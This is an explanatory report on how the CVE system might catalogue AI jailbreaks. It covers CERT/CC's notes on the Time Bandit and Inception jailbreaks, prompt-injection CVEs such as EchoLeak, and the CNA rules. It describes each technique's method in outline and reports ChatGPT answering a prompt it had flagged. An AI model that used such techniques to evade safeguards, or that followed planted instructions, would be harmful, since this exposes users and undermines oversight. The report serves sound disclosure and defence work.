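# Identifiers and catalogue records for AI jailbreak techniques

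## What does a vulnerability identifier do, and what would it name here?

A vulnerability identifier is a public number that stands for one security flaw. The best-known identifiers come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, an international effort that has catalogued flaws in software and hardware since 1999. A CVE identifier consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-1999-0067. It points to a CVE record, a short public entry that describes the flaw and names at least one product that has it. A vendor, a government agency and a hospital's IT department can all write CVE-1999-0067 and know they mean the same flaw without comparing descriptions.

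The vulnerability identifier system did not develop around the way language models fail. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and add classifiers and monitoring to stop harmful use. People keep finding ways past these safeguards, and the same method can appear on many models in very different wordings. Numbering these methods is difficult because it is hard to say what one number would stand for.

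### Jailbreaks and technique families

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should withhold. Prompt injection means getting an application to treat untrusted text as instructions. The two overlap, but either can happen without the other. If an email assistant reads a stranger's message, treats a line in it as an order, and forwards the user's files, that is prompt injection. It can happen without any failure of refusal training, because forwarding files is part of the assistant's job. Someone who persuades a plain chatbot to give weapons instructions has jailbroken it without using any third party's text.

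Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection in much the same way. They write that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection, which also includes data theft, misuse of tools and leaks of hidden prompts. They put more weight on whether an attack only elicits unsafe text or changes what an application does. A jailbreak that yields a bad paragraph from a chatbot without tools can produce a command in an agent that writes files and sends messages. So the harm depends heavily on the product around the model, even when the jailbreak is word for word the same.

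Jailbreaks also differ in generality. The most specific is a single prompt, the exact wording that one person sent to one model. Replacing the forbidden request in that prompt with a blank produces a template that anyone can fill in. A technique family is more general still, a set of jailbreaks that share an underlying method but differ in wording and targets.

One such family, which its reporter named "Inception", nests one fictional scene inside another. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws between researchers and vendors, described it in April 2025. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and almost exactly the same wording worked across them.

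An identifier for one Inception prompt would stop applying as soon as somebody changed a few words. One for the template would last longer, but only until someone wrote a new template based on the same idea. An identifier for the whole family would cover prompts that nobody has written yet, and it would still apply after a vendor had blocked every wording then in circulation.

The family is the most durable of these, but families can overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list role-play, multilingual, encoding and multi-turn persuasion attacks, among others, and they do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive, because many real attacks combine several. Inception seems to be an example, since it involves fiction, which puts it near role-play, and takes more than one turn.

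### Twelve names for one flaw

Software security had a similar naming problem in the 1990s. MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government, was trying to combine the output of its security tools, some of which scanned machines for flaws and some of which watched the network for attacks. Each tool had its own list of vulnerabilities, and no two lists used the same names. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One vendor's database called it "nfs-guess", another vendor's scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and a CERT advisory covered it together with other flaws under a title about patches for SunOS. The only way to match these entries was to read the descriptions and use judgment.

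Counting vulnerabilities was no easier, and Mann and Christey could not say how many there were in NFS. One scanner had 13 separate checks for NFS problems, each citing the same six CERT advisories. Searching one database returned 20 NFS entries, and searching another returned four.

The most quoted case is a flaw in phf, a sample program on early web servers, that let outsiders run commands on the machine. It later received the identifier CVE-1999-0067. *The Vulnerabilities of Developing on the Net* (Martin, 2001) lists twelve names for it from twelve organisations, including IBM's "ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1" and the Bugtraq mailing list's "PHF Attacks - Fun and games for the whole family". An earlier news report, Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000), put the count at ten. According to Route Fifty, the practical problem was that administrators could not apply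 a fix when they were unsure which flaw it fixed.

Translating directly between every pair of *n* databases requires maintaining *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, or 66 for twelve databases. If each database maps to one common list instead, twelve mappings are enough. Mann and Christey acknowledged that translating through the list can lose precision that a direct translation would keep, but they thought the list was still worthwhile. Each entry needed only a unique name and enough description to distinguish it from other entries. They intended the list to be only a "logical bridge" between databases, so that people who disagreed about what a vulnerability is could still use it.

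They had to decide how general an entry should be. They noted that zoologists can list animals by family, species or subspecies (bear, grizzly bear, Kodiak bear), and readers know what to expect from each list. The word "vulnerability" implied no particular level. They chose a level more specific than "buffer overflow" and more general than individual faults in individual pieces of software, mostly because existing tools already worked at about that level. Jailbreaks have no comparable convention to follow, and an entry could plausibly cover a prompt, a template or a family.

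### What people do with the number

According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the purpose of an identifier and its record is to let several parties share information with confidence that they mean the same vulnerability. Most of the identifier's practical uses follow from this purpose.

With a shared identifier, two researchers can discover that they have reported the same flaw in different words, and a vendor can merge their reports. One search for the identifier can find a CERT advisory, a vendor's bulletin and a news story about the flaw. When a scanner reports CVE identifiers, a company can see which of its machines are exposed and use the same identifiers to look up the fixes on the vendor's site. Martin pointed out that a common list also lets buyers compare which flaws each scanner checks for. Under the rules, whoever maintains a record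 should also add the repaired versions when they appear, so the record tracks fixes.

All of this depends on each identifier referring to a single flaw. Some published records now group several distinct vulnerabilities under one identifier, and the program's board spent much of a September 2026 meeting on the problem. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), members want to change the relevant "SHOULD" rules to "MUST", because scoring, scanning, incident response and exploit tracking all rely on the separation. Exposure checks also depend on the product data that accompanies an identifier. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent product names make it difficult to connect a flaw to the products that contain it. A hosted AI model that its vendor updates without notice is harder to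 identify precisely than a numbered software release.

### Who hands out the numbers

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE identifiers and publish the records, each within a stated scope. Many are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. According to the CVE Program, a board oversees the program and sets its direction, while MITRE, as the Secretariat, provides administrative support and maintains the infrastructure.

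Roots recruit, train and govern the CNAs, according to slides from MITRE (2023). A Top-Level Root heads each hierarchy and answers to the board. For a long time there were two Top-Level Roots, MITRE and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also sponsors the program. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became the third in December 2026, according to 商傳媒's *全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限* (2026). Bada (2026), in *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*, counted twenty CNAs already under ENISA by August, eight of which it had taken over from MITRE. One of the newcomers was a company that specialised in AI.

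A CNA of last resort handles flaws that fall outside every ordinary CNA's scope. MITRE, which is also the Secretariat and a Top-Level Root, runs one, but it doesn't cover anything in another Top-Level Root's hierarchy. Normally the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. This works well for a flaw in one company's product, but Inception was found in the products of eight suppliers and doesn't belong to any one of them.

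The CVE program is already under strain, which matters for any proposal to give it more to number. It nearly lost its US government funding in 2025, and the number of new CVEs has risen sharply since, largely because AI tools now find so many flaws. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts the total above 100,000 by mid-November. Unless the two figures count different things, both can be right only if the pace roughly doubled in those two months. At the July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that the CNAs of last resort now receive more findings that are incomplete or concern projects where nobody is clearly responsible.

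### Five kinds of entry

People who ask for "a CVE for jailbreaks" may mean different things, because security work uses five kinds of entry that are easy to confuse. Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging library Log4j, has all five. It let an outsider run code on a server by getting a certain string of text into the logs.

| Kind of entry | What one entry stands for | The entry for Log4Shell |
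|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | One flaw in a product | CVE-2021-44228 |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A type of weakness, in whatever product it occurs | CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data |
| Technique in MITRE ATT&CK or MITRE ATLAS | Something attackers do | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score | How severe one flaw is, from 0 to 10 | 10.0 |
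| Incident report | One event, with a victim and a date | An account by CISA and the FBI, from November 2022, of a break-in at a US federal agency |

(ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do on ordinary networks. ATLAS is its counterpart for AI systems, and this technique appears in both.)

Installing the fix removes only the vulnerability. A company that moves to a repaired version of Log4j is no longer exposed to CVE-2021-44228, but CWE-502 is as common as before because other programmers keep making the same kind of mistake in other products. The technique is still in use too, because an attacker who finds Log4j patched will look for another flaw in something that faces the internet. Nor does the fix undo the break-in at the federal agency, where the attackers got in through an unpatched server and installed software to mine cryptocurrency.

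The severity score causes the most confusion because it so often appears beside the identifier. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable told the CVE Program's forum that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, not whether an organisation should deal with it first. Even the severity score is not enough to set that priority. Abdullahi argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using the flaw, whether their own machines are exposed and what the business stands to lose.

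The confusion over the word "vulnerability" dates back to the start of CVE. In 1999, Mann and Christey noticed that makers of intrusion detectors used it to mean an attack signature, taxonomists used it to mean a type of fault, and companies used it to mean a risk to their own networks.

CERT/CC's treatment of Inception mixes the same kinds of entry. It described a method of attack, as an entry for a technique would. Because the method worked on so many services, CERT/CC inferred a "systemic weakness", which is the language of CWE. It called the jailbreak low in severity on its own, which is a rough score, and published its account as a vulnerability note, an advisory with a VU# number. If somebody then used Inception to write phishing emails and sent them to a bank's customers, that would be an incident. Each of these descriptions is correct, but they would lead to different records, maintained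 by different people. Which of the five kinds of entry does a jailbreak family need?

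## Has any jailbreak received a CVE identifier?

Probably no jailbreak of a model itself has received a CVE identifier. It is hard to be certain, because no label on CVE records reliably identifies jailbreaks, and somebody may have filed one under a heading like "improper input validation". Three jailbreaks had about as good a chance as any of receiving an identifier, because people reported them to CERT/CC, which contacted the vendors and published notes in 2025. The notes give no CVE identifier for any of the three. CVE records do exist for cases where somebody got a language model to ignore its instructions, but they tend to name the software around the model as the affected product.

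### A guardrail bypass in n8n

The nearest match is CVE-2026-56349, a flaw in n8n, a tool for linking applications and AI models into automated workflows. n8n's Guardrail node checks text passing through a workflow. In versions before 2.10.0, users could craft input that got past the node's default instructions, according to *CVE-2026-56349 Detail* (2026) in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's annotated copy of the CVE list. VulnCheck, a security company and CNA, supplied the record and scored the flaw 6.3 out of 10.

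Crafted input bypassed a safeguard, which resembles a jailbreak, but the record lists n8n as the product and doesn't mention a model. VulnCheck attributed the flaw to improper input validation. The default instructions come with the software, so n8n could fix the problem in a numbered release and tell everyone to upgrade. The flaw never affected people running the same model in another product, and the fix does nothing for them.

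Another catalogue had already listed what looks like the same flaw. Cybersecurity Help's *Protection Mechanism Failure in n8n* (2026) dates from April, twelve weeks before the NVD entry, and has no CVE identifier. It rates the severity as low, where VulnCheck chose medium, and gives a different type of weakness. Its own identifier, VU127201, looks like a CERT/CC number but isn't one. If the two entries describe the same flaw, this is the phf problem on a small scale, and a search for either type of weakness would have found only one of them.

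### When prompt injection gets a number

Prompt injection has its own weakness type, CWE-1427. Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines it as a fault in how a product builds prompts from outside data, so that the model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Its guidance on jailbreaking is that "the root cause might be a different weakness", but it does not identify one.

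Few records use the type so far. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a European vulnerability catalogue, listed 19 in October 2026, and a November count reached 29. These seven are fairly typical:

| CVE identifier | Product | What an attacker could do | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab, a platform for hosting code | Copy out the contents of a private issue | 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 |
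| CVE-2025-36730 | Windsurf, an AI code editor | Get the editor to follow planted instructions | None listed |
| CVE-2026-75130 | Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents | Steal credentials and delete files | None listed |
| CVE-2026-77931 | MoviePilot, a media library manager | Run commands on the host machine | None listed |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Run code without the required human consent | 0.8.5 |
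| CVE-2026-114107 | Vibe-Trading, a trading agent | Run commands with full control of the machine | 0.1.7 |
| CVE-2026-126767 | OpsTree REMS, a monitoring tool | Read the assistant's hidden instructions | None listed |

Most of these flaws allow data leaks or unauthorized commands, which would worry a security team whether or not a language model was involved. In EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), probably the best-known example, a crafted email could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data from a company's files.

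None of the seven products is a model. The Windsurf record lists Windsurf 1.10.7 as the affected product and mentions SWE-1 only as the model the editor was using. Another record, CVE-2026-123653, has a model developer's name in its title, but it concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding tool from a different developer, and the fix is a patch to that tool's code.

The model followed planted text, but the Vibe-Trading record attributes the fault to the agent software, which passed the model's commands straight to the operating system with no list of permitted commands and no approval step. A developer can fix that without making any model more resistant to planted text. A plain chatbot usually has no command-running step to fix, because the harmful output is the text itself.

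CWE-1427 can apply to models, because its definition includes weaknesses that arise in training that doesn't account for malicious input. A CNA could therefore apply it to a model and name the model as the product, but none of the ten most recent records in the November list names a model as the product.

GitLab, Amazon and Johnson Controls assigned four of those ten identifiers, each acting as the CNA for its own products. VulnCheck assigned another four, for smaller projects. GitLab found one of its flaws internally and learned of another, CVE-2024-3303, through its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

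The OpsTree REMS record is the hardest to classify. A logged-in user could get the chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck calls this prompt injection, but the attack used the user's own messages, as most jailbreaks do, and no text from a third party. If it counts as a jailbreak under a loose definition, then a jailbreak already has a CVE identifier. A stricter definition would cover only attacks on safeguards against harmful use, and would exclude this record because hiding a developer's instructions is a matter of confidentiality.

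Counting by weakness type gives only a rough figure, though. The n8n flaw is not listed under CWE-1427, and one of the ten records that are listed there doesn't seem to involve a language model. It concerns an installer for Johnson Controls' building-control software and describes the problem as "Search Order Hijacking", which means tricking a program into loading the wrong file. The number is probably a typing error for CWE-427, which covers that fault.

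### How many CVE records concern attacks on AI

Another approach is to classify the whole list by content. Maugeri (2025) did this for about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop. Because there were too many records to read manually, Maugeri built a system in which some AI agents propose classifications and others criticise them. The system labelled each record "AI Supply Chain" if it described a traditional flaw in software that AI products depend on, "Adversarial AI" if it described an attack on the AI itself, and "Non-AI" otherwise.

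About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, related to AI. Two thirds of those were supply-chain flaws, which made up 1.05% of all records. Adversarial AI made up 0.52%, or about 670 records in five years. Maugeri found that the effort to disclose such flaws dates mostly from 2024 onwards.

The figure of 670 can't be read as a count of jailbreaks, because Maugeri matched the adversarial records to a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST that also includes prompt injection, poisoned training data and attacks that extract private data from a model. The CWE-1427 records suggest that many of the 670 are prompt injection in applications. Some of the taxonomy's categories had so few CVE records that Maugeri called for more research on them.

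The category is also small enough for classification errors to matter. If the system had wrongly marked one in 200 of the non-AI records as adversarial, it would have produced about 630 false entries, nearly the size of the whole category. Short CVE descriptions make such errors more likely, and Maugeri recommends more detailed write-ups and the use of full advisories and other outside sources. The study is good evidence that attacks on AI are a small part of the CVE list, but much weaker evidence about whether the list includes any particular kind of attack.

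### Time Bandit

The "Time Bandit" jailbreak came closest to resembling an ordinary CVE case. It confuses a model about which period of history a conversation belongs to. David Kuszmar, an AI researcher, found in November 2024 that it worked on ChatGPT.

SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*, which draws on reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, says that Kuszmar tried to contact OpenAI directly about the jailbreak but failed. OpenAI's bug bounty, which had run since April 2023, excluded jailbreaks. Kuszmar eventually reported it through VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to receive reports and pass them to vendors. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its note, VU#733789, 45 days later.

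CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) has most of what a CVE record would need. It names one vendor and one product, "ChatGPT-4o" (a slightly muddled name that merges the ChatGPT service with the GPT-4o model inside it). It also calls the jailbreak a vulnerability, and CERT/CC had reproduced it several times in a row.

In those tests, ChatGPT removed the test prompt and said that it violated the usage policies, but then answered it anyway. This involved at least two failures. The model answered a request it should have refused, which is a failure of training and difficult to repair completely. The service also flagged the prompt but didn't stop the answer, which looks much more like an ordinary software bug. OpenAI could presumably have fixed the second failure without changing the model. The note treats both as one vulnerability.

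The note does not make clear what OpenAI did about the jailbreak. The main text says that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability" and quotes a spokesperson, who thanked the finder and said that the company was always working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks while keeping them useful. It gives no date or version number for the fix. Further down, the note lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says that CERT/CC has received no statement from the vendor. The spokesperson's comments may have reached CERT/CC through a channel other than VINCE. BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked on the morning CERT/CC published the note.

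CERT/CC also publishes its notes in CSAF, a machine-readable format with an optional field for a CVE identifier. The CSAF record for Time Bandit doesn't use that field, and its product list is empty, so a program that relied on the list could not connect the flaw to ChatGPT.

### Inception and a second jailbreak

Three months later CERT/CC published VU#667211, the note on Inception, another jailbreak Kuszmar had reported. The note also covers a jailbreak from Jacob Liddle, which starts by asking the model how it should not respond to a request. Inception affected eight services, and Liddle's jailbreak affected all of them except Meta's.

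CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025. It notified Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, less than three weeks before publication. Microsoft has no entry in the vendor section, although the text lists its Copilot among the affected services.

The vendor section lists six of the seven vendors as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks, and the CERT Coordination Center says it received no statement from any of the six. According to the main text, however, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Both can be true if the vendors replied informally, but the note doesn't show whether Gemini or Claude was still vulnerable to Inception in May 2025.

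The exception is DeepSeek, which replied on 27 March. Its status for Inception is "Not Affected", even though the text lists DeepSeek as affected. The reply explains the contradiction. The report had evidently included output that looked like DeepSeek's internal parameters and system prompt, but DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and nothing had leaked. It called the issue "a traditional jailbreak attack", not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its safeguards.

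DeepSeek denied that Inception made its model vulnerable but never denied that the technique worked on it, and the form had no way to record the difference. Any vendor that takes DeepSeek's view has no reason to ask for a CVE identifier, however well a jailbreak works.

The machine-readable version is even less informative. CERT/CC supports only two statuses in its CSAF records, "known affected" and "known not affected", so the record omits every vendor marked "Unknown". A company that loaded it into its security software would see only DeepSeek's product, marked "known not affected".

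There is no CVE identifier here either. The CSAF record describes two vulnerabilities and gives both the same identifier, VU#667211. The CERT Coordination Center also publishes the note as a simpler data file, in which the "cveids" field and the severity score fields are empty.

One VU# number therefore covers two techniques and the products of eight companies. CERT/CC subdivides its notes, but inconsistently. In the Inception note, VU#667211.1 is Kuszmar's technique and VU#667211.2 is Liddle's. In the Time Bandit note, the two sub-entries are two ways of starting the same technique, either by prompting ChatGPT directly or through its search feature.

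The Inception note could justify one CVE identifier for the shared weakness that CERT/CC inferred, two for the techniques, or fifteen if each technique needs a separate identifier for each service. This ambiguity hardly matters in an advisory, since a person will read the text and work out what is meant. It would matter a great deal for CVE identifiers, because people count them and match them by machine.

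### CERT/CC's offer to issue identifiers

CERT/CC has since said that it can issue CVE identifiers for AI flaws. In July 2026, its parent institute at Carnegie Mellon announced that it had helped build FLARE-AI, a platform where anyone can report an AI flaw and have the report sent to CERT/CC and others. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the institute's AI security response team, says that someone who finds a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors share it. CERT/CC can check, and she says it can then issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes to alert every affected vendor and user.

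That describes Inception fairly well, but McIlvenny was speaking of AI flaws in general, which include application bugs of the kind that already get CVE identifiers. The announcement gives no example of a jailbreak with one. CERT/CC may have issued one since, but the Time Bandit record, which it revised that same month, on 27 July 2026, has none.

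## Do the CVE Program's rules allow one?

The CVE Program's rules neither forbid nor require an identifier for a jailbreak technique. Version 4.2.0 of the rules for CNAs, which took effect on 25 August 2026, has no rule specific to jailbreaks. Several of its general rules still apply to them, and some of these favour assigning an identifier while others weigh against it.

Time Bandit is a convenient test case because it is public, involves one vendor and already has a description from CERT/CC. It is older than this version of the rules, but it has no identifier yet, so the current rules would apply to any request made now.

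In the CVE Program's rules, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" set requirements for a CNA, "SHOULD" and "SHOULD NOT" mark recommendations, and "MAY" leaves the choice to the CNA. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, while more of the rules on what goes into a record are binding.

### Is harmful output a security problem?

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first requires a product weakness that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". These are the traditional goals of computer security: keeping data secret and unaltered, and keeping systems running. The second describes conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon separates the two parts, so it isn't clear whether a flaw has to satisfy both or just one.

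Time Bandit fits the first half poorly. ChatGPT stayed available, and the jailbreak altered nobody's data. Confidentiality is more arguable, because the user obtained something that OpenAI meant ChatGPT to withhold. But confidentiality normally concerns somebody's data, such as a customer's files, and most of a model's information about malware, for example, comes from public text. The case would be much stronger if a jailbreak extracted real secrets from a model's training data. The leak would then be the obvious thing to give a CVE ID, with the jailbreak as one way to cause it.

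The second half suits Time Bandit better. In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT flagged the prompt as a violation of OpenAI's usage policies, so there was an explicit policy, though it is less certain that it was a *security* policy. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a service, and a customer who ignores it hasn't necessarily broken into anything, any more than someone who sends spam from their own email account. But OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests whatever the user has agreed to, which looks more like a security control than terms of service. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, also found that two vendors, Atlassian and Anthropic, describe jailbreaking as circumventing a model's "built-in security measures and ethical guidelines".

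Under rule 4.1.4, CNAs should not treat a physical attack as a vulnerability unless the product has a security feature, a supported claim or a policy that defends against it. For example, if a phone is designed to erase its data after too many wrong passwords and a thief can get around that, the phone has a vulnerability, but a phone that never had the feature does not. By the same logic, a vendor that advertises safeguards against weapons instructions has made a claim that a jailbreak can violate. The CVE Program doesn't extend this logic to AI, but it lets each CNA judge whether a security "policy or claim" has been violated.

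Rule 4.1.2 does little to settle the question. Under it, CNAs should not count something as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, and the examples of impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, or "another violation of security policy". On a narrow reading, somebody using Time Bandit gains no access, since they have the same account and model as before. On a wide reading, they gain access to answers that the safeguards had blocked. The third example repeats the definition's reference to security policy, so whether a CNA finds that Time Bandit passes the rule depends on whether it thinks OpenAI's policy is a security policy.

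### Getting past an imperfect defence

Rule 4.1.6 is a bigger obstacle. Under it, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. Antivirus software is the obvious example, because malware authors keep finding new ways to disguise files from scanners, and the CVE list would fill up quickly if every disguise got a number. Jailbreaks look much the same, since people keep finding new ones, vendors keep blocking them, and nobody expects the safeguards to catch everything.

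The comparison works best for classifiers and monitoring, whose job is detection. It is looser for refusal training. A virus scanner is a separate program that protects something else, whereas refusal training is part of the model, so a jailbreak makes the product itself misbehave. A CNA could reasonably conclude that 4.1.6 covers only the classifiers, or that it covers any defence that works most of the time, including refusal training.

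One of the rule's two example exceptions is a defence that is "fundamentally ineffective". Even a jailbreak that worked every time on every model would not show this of refusal training, because models would still refuse most people who asked directly. If refusal training were fundamentally ineffective, that would justify an entry for refusal training rather than for Time Bandit.

The other exception is for a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented the defence. One part of Time Bandit fits this fairly well, because ChatGPT flagged the prompt but failed to stop the answer. A CNA could assign that bug an identifier under 4.1.6 without deciding whether jailbreaks in general are vulnerabilities. However, the identifier would cover only the failure to stop the answer. Once OpenAI corrected that, the flaw would count as fixed, even if the model still got confused about the time period.

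The n8n guardrail bypass probably belongs under this exception too, since the fault lay in one product's default instructions.

### Rules that favour an identifier

Under rule 4.1.13, CNAs may decide that "sociotechnical and other changes over time" have created new vulnerabilities or new types of vulnerability. The examples include growth in computing power, which has made some old cryptographic algorithms insecure, and a change in attitudes to protocols that send data as plain text. Software that used these protocols behaved as it always had, but people stopped finding that acceptable.

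Expectations of AI have shifted too. Many people expect a chatbot to refuse to write an abusive message, although, as Piao and colleagues point out, nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to stop it from improving the grammar of one. A CNA could argue that, because people now expect refusal, a failure to refuse is a new type of vulnerability.

The rule's examples don't fully support this argument. Plain-text protocols let eavesdroppers read data, and weak cryptography lets attackers read or forge it, so both concern confidentiality or integrity. In these cases, people became less tolerant of a kind of harm that security specialists already recognised. To assign CVE IDs to jailbreaks on this basis, a CNA would have to go further and recognise a new kind of harm. Rule 4.1.13 uses "MAY", so at most it permits a CNA to do this.

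Under rule 4.2.3, CNAs must not use the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier, and the rule's examples include artificial intelligence. A CNA therefore can't refuse to assign one to a jailbreak only because the flaw is in an AI model. It can refuse on the grounds that the jailbreak has no security impact, since that reason could apply to any product. Rules 4.1.2 and 4.1.6 both provide grounds for refusal that don't depend on the type of technology.

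Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. Jailbreaks fit that description well. But the rule applies only when the CNA itself is in doubt, so it doesn't cover one that is convinced by 4.1.6, even if half of its peers disagree. Early assignments could still have a lasting effect, because if a consensus forms around a "Vulnerability-like" issue, the CVE Program must consider changing its rules (4.4.4).

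CNAs should also disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to act on it or assess the risk (4.2.2.2). For example, a company whose tutoring app for children runs on another company's model would probably want to know about a new jailbreak, because it might need to add its own filter. But this rule applies only after a CNA has decided that the jailbreak is a vulnerability, so it can't settle the main dispute.

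No binding rule seems to stop a CNA from assigning Time Bandit a CVE ID, and none requires it to, so two careful CNAs could reach opposite decisions without breaking the rules.

### Filling in the record

Suppose a CNA did decide to number Time Bandit. These are the main things the record would have to contain:

| Required content | Rule | What a Time Bandit record could have |
|---|---|---|
| At least one affected product, identified by details such as names, versions and dates | 5.1.3 | OpenAI's ChatGPT, as of January 2025 |
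| At least one product with the status "affected" or "unknown" | 5.1.4 | "Affected", because CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak |
| The type or cause of the vulnerability | 5.1.7 | No obvious CWE entry |
| A description in English | 5.1.9, 5.2.5 | One sentence on confusing the model about the historical period |
| At least one public reference | 5.1.10 | CERT/CC's note, VU#733789 |
| A tag, if every listed product exists only as a hosted service | 5.1.11.1 | "exclusively-hosted-service" |

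If a hosted chatbot has no version number that outsiders can check, a CNA can meet the product requirement by using dates. The program also has a tag for hosted services, so running only on the vendor's servers doesn't disqualify a product. For Inception, a CNA could name the services and mark any untested ones "unknown". The program's counting rules determine whether that would make one record or several.

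However, a CNA couldn't create a CVE record for a technique family in the abstract. The record would have to be about Inception in named products. If Inception worked on a model released next year, the record wouldn't apply to that model until somebody added it.

The type of weakness is harder to supply. Rule 5.1.7 requires a type or cause and recommends taking it from CWE, which has no clear entry for jailbreaking. The CNA could describe the cause in its own words. Since August, it can also leave the cause open for a while if it can't determine one when it publishes the record (5.1.7.1). For a jailbreak, finding the cause could take a long time, because it is often hard to say why one wording gets past a model and another doesn't.

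### OpenAI's refusal, and what happens next

The rules allow either answer, so it matters who decides. Under the program's "right of first refusal", OpenAI gets the first chance to assign a CVE ID to a flaw in ChatGPT, because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products and services.

OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy on assigning CVE identifiers, dated 20 November 2025. It classes them, along with hallucinations and policy bypasses, as "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and asks people to report those through other channels. OpenAI assigns identifiers to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes, but it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues".

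Time Bandit falls under both exclusions, because it is a jailbreak and ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. The second exclusion would probably also cover the narrower bug in how ChatGPT handled the flagged prompt. Only the first exclusion would apply to a jailbreak of a model that OpenAI lets people download.

The exclusion of jailbreaks is probably compatible with the CVE Program's rules, because it is based on the kind of harm and not on the technology. The server-side exclusion is more doubtful. Rule 4.2.3 includes cloud technology among its examples, so a CNA can't refuse an identifier solely because the product runs in its cloud. OpenAI could reply that users don't have to do anything when it repairs its own servers, and that the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. But rule 4.2.2.1 recommends an identifier for any vulnerability that is within the CNA's scope, is supported by reasonable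 evidence and is or will be public. It makes no exception for flaws that require no action from users.

OpenAI's refusal isn't final if the flaw is already public. Under 4.2.1.2, the decision passes to a Root, one of the bodies that supervise CNAs, if the supplier does any of the following:

- documents in advance that it won't assign an identifier
- says so within 72 hours of the request
- fails to respond within 72 hours

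OpenAI's policy looks like the advance notice that the first condition describes, so a person asking about Time Bandit might not have to wait the 72 hours. The Root must then decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it must direct a CNA of last resort, or another CNA with a suitable scope, to assign an identifier no more than 72 hours after it learned of the refusal. CERT/CC would be a natural choice, as it handled the case in the first place. (A supplier also gives up first refusal if the only way to ask it for an identifier comes with terms that get in the way of assigning and publishing one.)

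OpenAI can't veto an identifier for a public jailbreak, but the Root would have to interpret the same ambiguous rules. It wouldn't have to defer much to OpenAI's opinion, because Rule 4.1.1 recommends that CNAs agree with a supplier who finds that a vulnerability exists, and there is no matching rule for a supplier who denies it. OpenAI's phrase "AI model safety vulnerabilities" is weak evidence that it has admitted one exists, since it uses the phrase for issues to which it won't assign identifiers.

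Different Roots might also give different answers, because they can issue extra guidance to their own CNAs, partly to adapt the program to different industries, legal regimes and cultures. ENISA could in principle take a broader view of jailbreaks than MITRE does. Inception would be even harder to settle, because several suppliers might each claim the right of first refusal. If CNAs with overlapping scopes can't agree, the decision goes to the lowest-level body they share, which could be the Council of Roots.

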